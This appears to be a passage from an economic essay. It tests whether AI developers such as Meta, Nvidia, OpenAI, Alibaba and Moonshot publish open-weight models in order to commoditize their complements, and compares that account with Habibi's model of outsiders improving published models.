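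The licence clause did not deter hosts. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) names six of them at launch, as well as OpenRouter. The clause applies only to companies that sell access. A business that runs the model for itself needs no agreement, which limits what hosts can charge their largest customers. Meta showed the model running on two Apple desktop computers. Application developers also get the model free, and their work is the best candidate for a complement of Meta's own services.

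In September, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that carries out tasks for its users on Meta's infrastructure (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026). The free terms also seem to let a competitor build a rival agent on Muse Spark Open, so the licence protects Meta's sales of model access better than it protects its consumer products. That fits the first prediction, but it also means that by October 2026 Meta was not trying to make hosted access as cheap as it could be.

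### Paying with data

The cheapest row in the table is Muse Spark at the "Contributor" price, which Meta has offered since August to customers who let it train on their inputs and outputs. Vercel's *Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor* confirms that the weights are the same as in the standard version. At the mix assumed here, Contributor access costs one-sixteenth as much as standard access. LiteLLM notes that the offer has no end date, but that customers can make only 100 requests a minute instead of 3,000.

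Many businesses can't accept the terms. Vercel advises customers to keep personal data and clients' code out of the Contributor service, and warns that an AI agent may read neighbouring files and send Meta more than the developer intended. In *The ads model reimagines AI APIs*, Tunguz notes that corporate contracts generally forbid suppliers from training on customer data. He compares the arrangement to advertising, where people also get something cheap in return for their data.

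The Contributor price makes models very cheap for a developer who is experimenting, as Spolsky's rule recommends. But only one seller offers that price, so the models are not commoditized. An independent host that doesn't train models would struggle to match the offer because it has much less use for the data. The arrangement also raises L, because Meta loses the data as well as the sale when a customer moves to another host. This gives Meta a new reason to want the traffic on its own servers. On the whole, the Contributor price counts against the idea that Meta wants many companies competing to sell its models.

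### Competition from free Chinese models

The second prediction fares worst in October. Chinese companies had already taken the lead in open-weight models by August, and some of their models rivalled the best American systems, according to Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). Meta's own test results, reported by Riley, show Muse Spark Open behind several Chinese models at coding. It scored 76.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, below Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 85, and also below GLM 5.3 and Qwen3.8. Meta released its model even though developers who wanted a free coding model already had three stronger ones to choose from.

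A defender could reply that free models are not all good at the same things. Muse Spark Open came first, with 89.2, on MCP-Atlas, which tests whether a model given a task in plain language can work out which of 220 software tools to use, and in what order. It also had little American competition. On JobBench, a test of AI agents, it scored 61.8, against 31.1 for Thinking Machines' Inkling and 27.2 for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. For a customer who can't or won't use a Chinese model, Muse Spark Open is a large improvement over those two.

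Chinese models may also be an unreliable supply. PPC Land reported in summer 2026 that access to models had come to depend on export policy and government lists of restricted companies. Gwern's insurance argument would then give someone a reason to pay for an American alternative. It is less clear why Meta should pay for one, since it has Muse Wonder and no longer needs an outside supplier.

Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI lab, gave reasons closer to those in Zuckerberg's essay. Citing Bloomberg, Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Wang expects open models to dominate and wants the centre of their development to remain in the United States. He also expects Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open, and welcomes that. He seems more concerned with whose technology becomes the standard than with lowering prices. Kitson also mentions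 a regulatory motive, since the EU's AI Act exempts some open-source models from documentation rules. But the exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risks, so it is a better reason to publish Glimmer than an 816-billion-parameter model.

On Muse Wonder, Wang said that Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons. That policy is in tension with Zuckerberg's warning about developers who keep powerful models for themselves. Meta does sell access to Wonder, but OpenAI and Anthropic also sell access to their models. Keeping Wonder closed also fits the first prediction, since Wonder costs four times as much as Muse Spark. Meta had both security and profit reasons to keep Wonder closed, so the decision doesn't show which of them mattered.

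In November Meta targeted buyers who want cheaper models. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) presents Muse Ember, a model for routine work such as extracting information from documents, and estimates that it matches the best score of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 at about a third of the cost. Low cost is also the main attraction of open models, so Meta now competes with the companies that host them for some customers.

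## Whether what a company sells predicts what it releases

If the explanation applies generally, companies that sell something people use with models should publish their models, and companies that sell access to models should keep theirs closed. Meta is an awkward test because Llama was mainly an input to its own products, and Meta later began selling access to models too. Some other developers have simpler businesses, which makes them clearer tests.

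### Companies that sell or rent chips

Nvidia is the clearest case. It sells chips and computer systems for AI, and nobody can run a model without such hardware. NVIDIA (2026) reports in its annual review that data centres brought in $194 billion of its $216 billion revenue in the 2026 fiscal year. It also publishes Nemotron, a family of open-weight models, along with much of the data and software it uses to train them. In the review, Nvidia gives Spolsky's reason for doing so, which is that open models let more people build things with AI, which increases demand for hardware.

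Bryan Catanzaro, one of the executives in charge of Nemotron, gave two reasons for building open models in Interconnects' *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro*, an interview from January 2026. The first is that Nvidia has to understand how models work to decide what its next chips should do, and its customers guard that knowledge because it is so expensive to acquire. The second is that Nvidia has a chance to sell more systems whenever AI grows. He called Nemotron "a business decision" and said it was not charity.

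Nvidia evidently learns about chip design from Nemotron. NVIDIA's *Open Secret* credits the project with discovering a compact number format, using four bits per parameter, that is influencing the company's future systems. But Nvidia could learn about chip design from a model it kept private, so only the chance to sell more systems is a reason to publish.

But OpenAI and Anthropic also run closed models on Nvidia's chips, so demand for chips alone does not explain why Nvidia would favour open ones. 鲍, in *英伟达开源战略升级*, an article on a Chinese business news site, explains it by the concentration of Nvidia's customers. Three direct customers supplied 54 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to 26 April 2026, although some of them may be distributors or system makers. The largest buyers of computing power are also designing their own chips, and nearly a million of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips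 serve Anthropic's Claude. Thousands of smaller companies, each running a different model, would find it much harder to replace Nvidia, so its interest in open models fits Gwern's version of the principle.

Nvidia's planned spending on open models looks affordable. The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap* reports that the company plans to spend $26 billion on them over five years, citing a regulatory filing and executives' interviews with Wired. But *Nvidia Commits $26 Billion in Cloud Compute to Build Open-Weight AI Models* describes the sum as cloud computing for internal research and development, so part of it may go to other projects. Even if all of it went to open models, the cost would average $5.2 billion a year. Nvidia made about 60 cents of operating profit on each dollar of revenue in fiscal 2026. At that margin, it would need about $8.7 billion of extra sales a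 year to break even, or 4 per cent of its revenue.

Nvidia has since spent more. According to 量子位's *英伟达400亿押注开源，边卖铲子边挖矿* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, Nvidia agreed in August to invest $1 billion in the start-up Poolside and pay another $6 billion for non-exclusive use of Poolside's model-building technology. Martindale's *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington* (2026) reports that Nvidia launched Nemotron 4 Super in December.

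Nvidia runs the risk that Sun ran with Java, because a free model can also run on chips from AMD, which is competing for that work. Nvidia even planned an open platform for AI agents, NemoClaw, that works on other makers' hardware. But Nvidia is better protected than Sun was, because developers have been building on CUDA, its system for programming its chips, for twenty years. When the interviewer, Nathan Lambert, suggested that Nvidia gains if open research happens on CUDA, Catanzaro replied that the company was not trying to prevent competition but was "very self-interested" in staying close to researchers.

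Although Catanzaro had already stated Nvidia's commercial motive, the company talks more about the national interest in its public campaigning. Fortune (2026) describes a July letter, led by Nvidia and Microsoft, that defended open-weight models as important to American competitiveness, and Nvidia presented its December models as advancing US technology leadership. A company can therefore have a commercial motive and still emphasize patriotism in public, which matters when interpreting Zuckerberg's August essay.

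CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia's chips, also fits the pattern. Gwern's *Laws of Tech* lists it as an early funder of EleutherAI, a research group that set out to build an open equivalent of GPT-3 after OpenAI kept the original closed. A chip-rental company gains from any good model that its customers can run themselves. But Gwern infers the motive from CoreWeave's business and quotes nobody from the company.

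### Companies that sell models

OpenAI stopped publishing its language models once it began selling access to GPT-3, as the explanation predicts. *Laws of Tech* mentions one exception, the speech-to-text model Whisper, which OpenAI connected to its paid text models so that people could talk to them. Gwern remarks that competitors made money from speech recognition but OpenAI didn't.

Whisper is therefore a complement of what OpenAI sells, but this case has the same weakness as the Llama case. OpenAI could have put Whisper in its own products without publishing it. Publication helps OpenAI only if outside developers use Whisper to build voice applications and then pay OpenAI to process the transcribed text. They can just as easily send that text to a competitor.

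In 2025 OpenAI also published gpt-oss, a pair of language models that were substitutes for its paid models rather than complements. They probably did little damage to sales. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* puts the larger gpt-oss in a class of models that balance performance and price well enough to run locally, and people who want that are not the best customers for hosted access. Google has followed a similar policy for longer. Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, an economist's study of why companies publish models, notes that Google keeps its largest models closed and publishes smaller ones. So the prediction that companies selling access publish no models is false, but these cases are consistent with a weaker prediction, that such companies keep their best models closed.

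It is also hard to say what the explanation predicts for Google, because cheap models help its cloud business but, as Gwern warns, threaten its search advertising. He contrasts Google with Microsoft, which had little to lose if AI disrupted search because its search engine, Bing, earned so little, and which benefits as AI makes its cloud and office software more valuable.

Stability AI had no such business to protect or promote. By Gwern's account, it paid to develop the Stable Diffusion image generators and published them, then found little demand for its hosted service or for customized models. Hobbyists, cheap hosts and specialized companies such as NovelAI benefited instead, while Midjourney, OpenAI and Adobe built successful businesses on image models they kept closed. The case supports Spolsky's advice, since a company that gave away its main product without a profitable complement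 did badly. But the explanation would have wrongly predicted that Stability AI would not publish its models.

### The Chinese developers

DeepSeek and Moonshot are harder to explain. Both sell access to the same strong models they publish, which lets other hosts undercut them.

Moonshot may lose less by releasing its weights than one would expect, because its models are hard to run. A guest on Interconnects said that just loading Kimi K3 takes a whole server of Nvidia's B300 chips. Lambert signed up for Moonshot's $200 coding plan instead, and cheaper plans are available at about $40 and $100. He also reports in Interconnects that demand is very high for the coding plans of Moonshot and another Chinese developer, Z.ai, even though their models are open. Most people would rather pay for a cheap, convenient interface than work out how to run a model themselves.

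The free Kimi K3 weights are an input to Moonshot's coding plan, not a complement of it by the ordinary definition. They are also an input to every competing host's service, so if another host offers Kimi K3 for less, some of Moonshot's subscribers will leave. That gives Moonshot a reason to keep the weights private.

Moonshot's gain is more likely to be attention. Lambert argues that one good open model can win a company many users without sales contracts or a marketing campaign, and that many AI companies have raised large sums with less. This is an ordinary marketing motive, and it may be temporary. In Interconnects' *Teaching Everyone to Fish for Tokens*, he describes developers of open models experimenting with licences that give them a share of the revenue others earn. A company with a lucrative complement would need such licences less.

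Alibaba is difficult for another reason. It rents out computers, so like CoreWeave it should want good free models, and for years it published its Qwen models. In November 2026, however, it launched Qwen4-Max, which it says rivals the best American systems, and Bloomberg reported that it did not release the weights. A defender of the theory can reply that keeping the model closed makes customers come to Alibaba to use it, when they could run an open model on any company's cloud. But that reason would have applied equally to the earlier models. To predict whether Alibaba will release a model, one would need to know how much it earns from each kind of customer.

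### Habibi's alternative

Habibi offers an explanation that does not require the company to sell a complement. In his model, a company publishes its technology so that outsiders will improve it, and gives up immediate sales by doing so.

The company owns some of the applications that can use a language model, and other companies own the rest. Every application improves the underlying model as its owner spends computing power on fitting the two together. If the company keeps its model closed, it can charge outsiders for access, but only its own work improves the model:

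next quality = q + ψK

If it publishes, it earns nothing from access, but everyone's work counts:

next quality = q + ψK + φJ

Here q is the model's present quality, K is the computing power the company uses, and J is the computing power outsiders use. The parameters ψ and φ measure how much each unit of computing power improves the model. Keeping the model closed has a further disadvantage, because outsiders who turn to the best existing open model improve that one instead.

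Habibi proves that if there is a level of quality at which publishing a model and keeping it closed are worth the same to a company, the company should publish below that level and keep the model closed above it. A model that is barely better than the free alternative would sell for very little, so the company loses little by giving it away. He also proves that a company that plans to stay closed should charge less than the price that maximizes its current revenue, to keep customers from strengthening the open rival. Meta's low price for Muse Spark 1.1 would fit this, though it has simpler explanations.

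Habibi's best-known prediction is that companies owning a middling share of applications will be the most open. A company with few applications of its own gains little from a better model, so it prefers to sell access, while a company that owns nearly all of them has few outsiders left to learn from. As a rough illustration, the share of applications a company owns multiplied by the share it doesn't is under 5 per cent if it owns 5 or 95 per cent of them, and 25 per cent if it owns half. But the sales a company gives up by publishing also shrink as its share grows, so this argument alone doesn't prove that very large companies will be less open. Habibi gets that result from simulations, and says that the values he chose for them should not be taken literally.

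To measure quality, he took 86 language models from a Stanford database and compared their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning marked out of 100, with the score of the best open model when each appeared. Each additional 10 points of lead over the best open model was associated with a 10 to 11 percentage point lower chance of publication. For-profit developers were 14 to 18 percentage points less likely to publish than others. Large technology companies were 21 percentage points more likely to publish than other for-profit developers, and about as likely as non-profit ones.

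The estimate for large technology companies is weak because it covers only Google, Meta and Microsoft, and its margin of error runs from roughly 3 to 39 points. Meta may account for much of the estimate, since it published more of its models than the other two. The database had MMLU scores for only some models, probably the better ones. A correlation also can't show why a company published its models.

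Habibi also looked at activity on GitHub, a site for sharing software, after Meta released the first Llama. He compared about 6,400 people who had worked on language-model research code with 4,800 who had contributed to projects outside AI. The researchers' activity rose by 40 to 140 per cent relative to the others, depending on the method and the period. He warns against firmly concluding that the release caused the rise, since interest in language models was growing quickly in early 2023 anyway. A company can only use improvements that people share, and when Habibi counted only contributions to public projects, the increase was clear among academics but not among researchers in industry.

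Much of this fits the complement account equally well. A better model is worth more as a product, so both accounts predict that developers will keep it closed. Large technology companies are likely to have both complements to promote and applications to improve. Qwen4-Max fits Habibi's rule about quality if it is as far ahead of open models as Alibaba implies.

The accounts differ in how the company must benefit from the release. Under Habibi's, it has to use outsiders' improvements in its own products, and it doesn't matter whether models become cheaper. Under the complement account, models have to become cheaper and the company has to sell more of something else, even if nobody improves the model. Habibi's account fits Meta better in one respect, because it treats the model as an input from the start. It also makes sense of a licence like Muse Spark Open's, which lets developers change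 the model freely but restricts companies that would compete to sell it.

Nvidia fits both accounts. Its concern about a few powerful customers fits the complement account, but it also learns from outsiders. Nvidia says that Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's R1 helped it build better training data for Nemotron, though it could have used those models without publishing its own. On Nvidia's podcast, Catanzaro argued that open technologies develop faster because separate organizations don't have to keep reinventing the same things, which is close to Habibi's mechanism.

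The Chinese start-ups are a problem for both accounts. Habibi's model predicts that small companies will prefer to sell access, and that once good open models exist, only large companies will find it worthwhile to develop new ones. Moonshot is small compared with Google or Meta, yet it developed Kimi K3 when many good open models already existed. His rule about quality may still help explain the release, since a developer with close open competitors has only a small lead to give away.

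Jamison and Yu found that openness loses money in the short term. This doesn't settle the question, because in both accounts companies accept a loss now for a gain later.

### What would count against the explanation

Gwern complains that people explain corporate giveaways with "fully general unfalsifiable claims" such as good publicity. His own theory is open to the same complaint, because most large companies sell enough things that a critic can find one that complements whatever the company releases and another that competes with whatever it withholds.

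| Company | Business that favours publishing | Business that favours staying closed | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips and systems | Very little | Published Nemotron |
| CoreWeave | Chip rental | Very little | Funded an open version of GPT-3 |
| Google | Cloud computing | Search adverts, model access | Published small models, kept the best closed |
| Alibaba | Cloud computing | Model access | Published earlier Qwen models, kept Qwen4-Max closed |
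| OpenAI | Paid text models, for Whisper | Model access | Published Whisper and gpt-oss, kept its best models closed |
| Moonshot | None, unless coding plans count | Model access | Published Kimi K3 |

The explanation gives a clear prediction only for Nvidia, CoreWeave and Moonshot, and its prediction for Moonshot is wrong. Almost any release decision by Google or Alibaba would have been consistent with the explanation.

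The explanation is flexible partly because people use "complement" loosely. In Interconnects, Lambert writes that Nvidia and Meta are both commoditizing their complements, Meta by releasing a model strong enough to slow the growth of OpenAI and Anthropic. But OpenAI and Anthropic sell substitutes for Meta's own paid models. Hurting a competitor may be an excellent reason to release a model, but calling that commoditizing a complement would stretch the term to cover almost any price war.

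A researcher could test the explanation fairly by naming each developer's complements in advance and checking whether cheaper models would increase their sales. They could then repeat Habibi's comparison with more developers, replacing his category of large technology companies with the share of each developer's revenue that comes from those complements. If that share did not help predict which developers release their weights, after controlling for model quality, the explanation would fail as a general account, although it might still hold for Nvidia.

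Changes over time would also test the explanation. A developer that starts earning more from model access should become less open, as Meta did, and one that moves into chips or cloud computing should become more open. If Alibaba's cloud rental grew much faster than its model sales but it kept closing its best models, that would count against the explanation.

Nvidia is the most important test of the explanation. Lambert thinks it is the only company with an obvious financial reason to publish its models, and expects that the profits will have to appear within a few years. If people who use open models buy few extra chips and Nvidia keeps paying for its Nemotron models anyway, it must have some other reason, perhaps chip research or politics. It would count more strongly against the explanation if Nvidia kept its best models closed and charged for access while still earning most of its money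 from chips.
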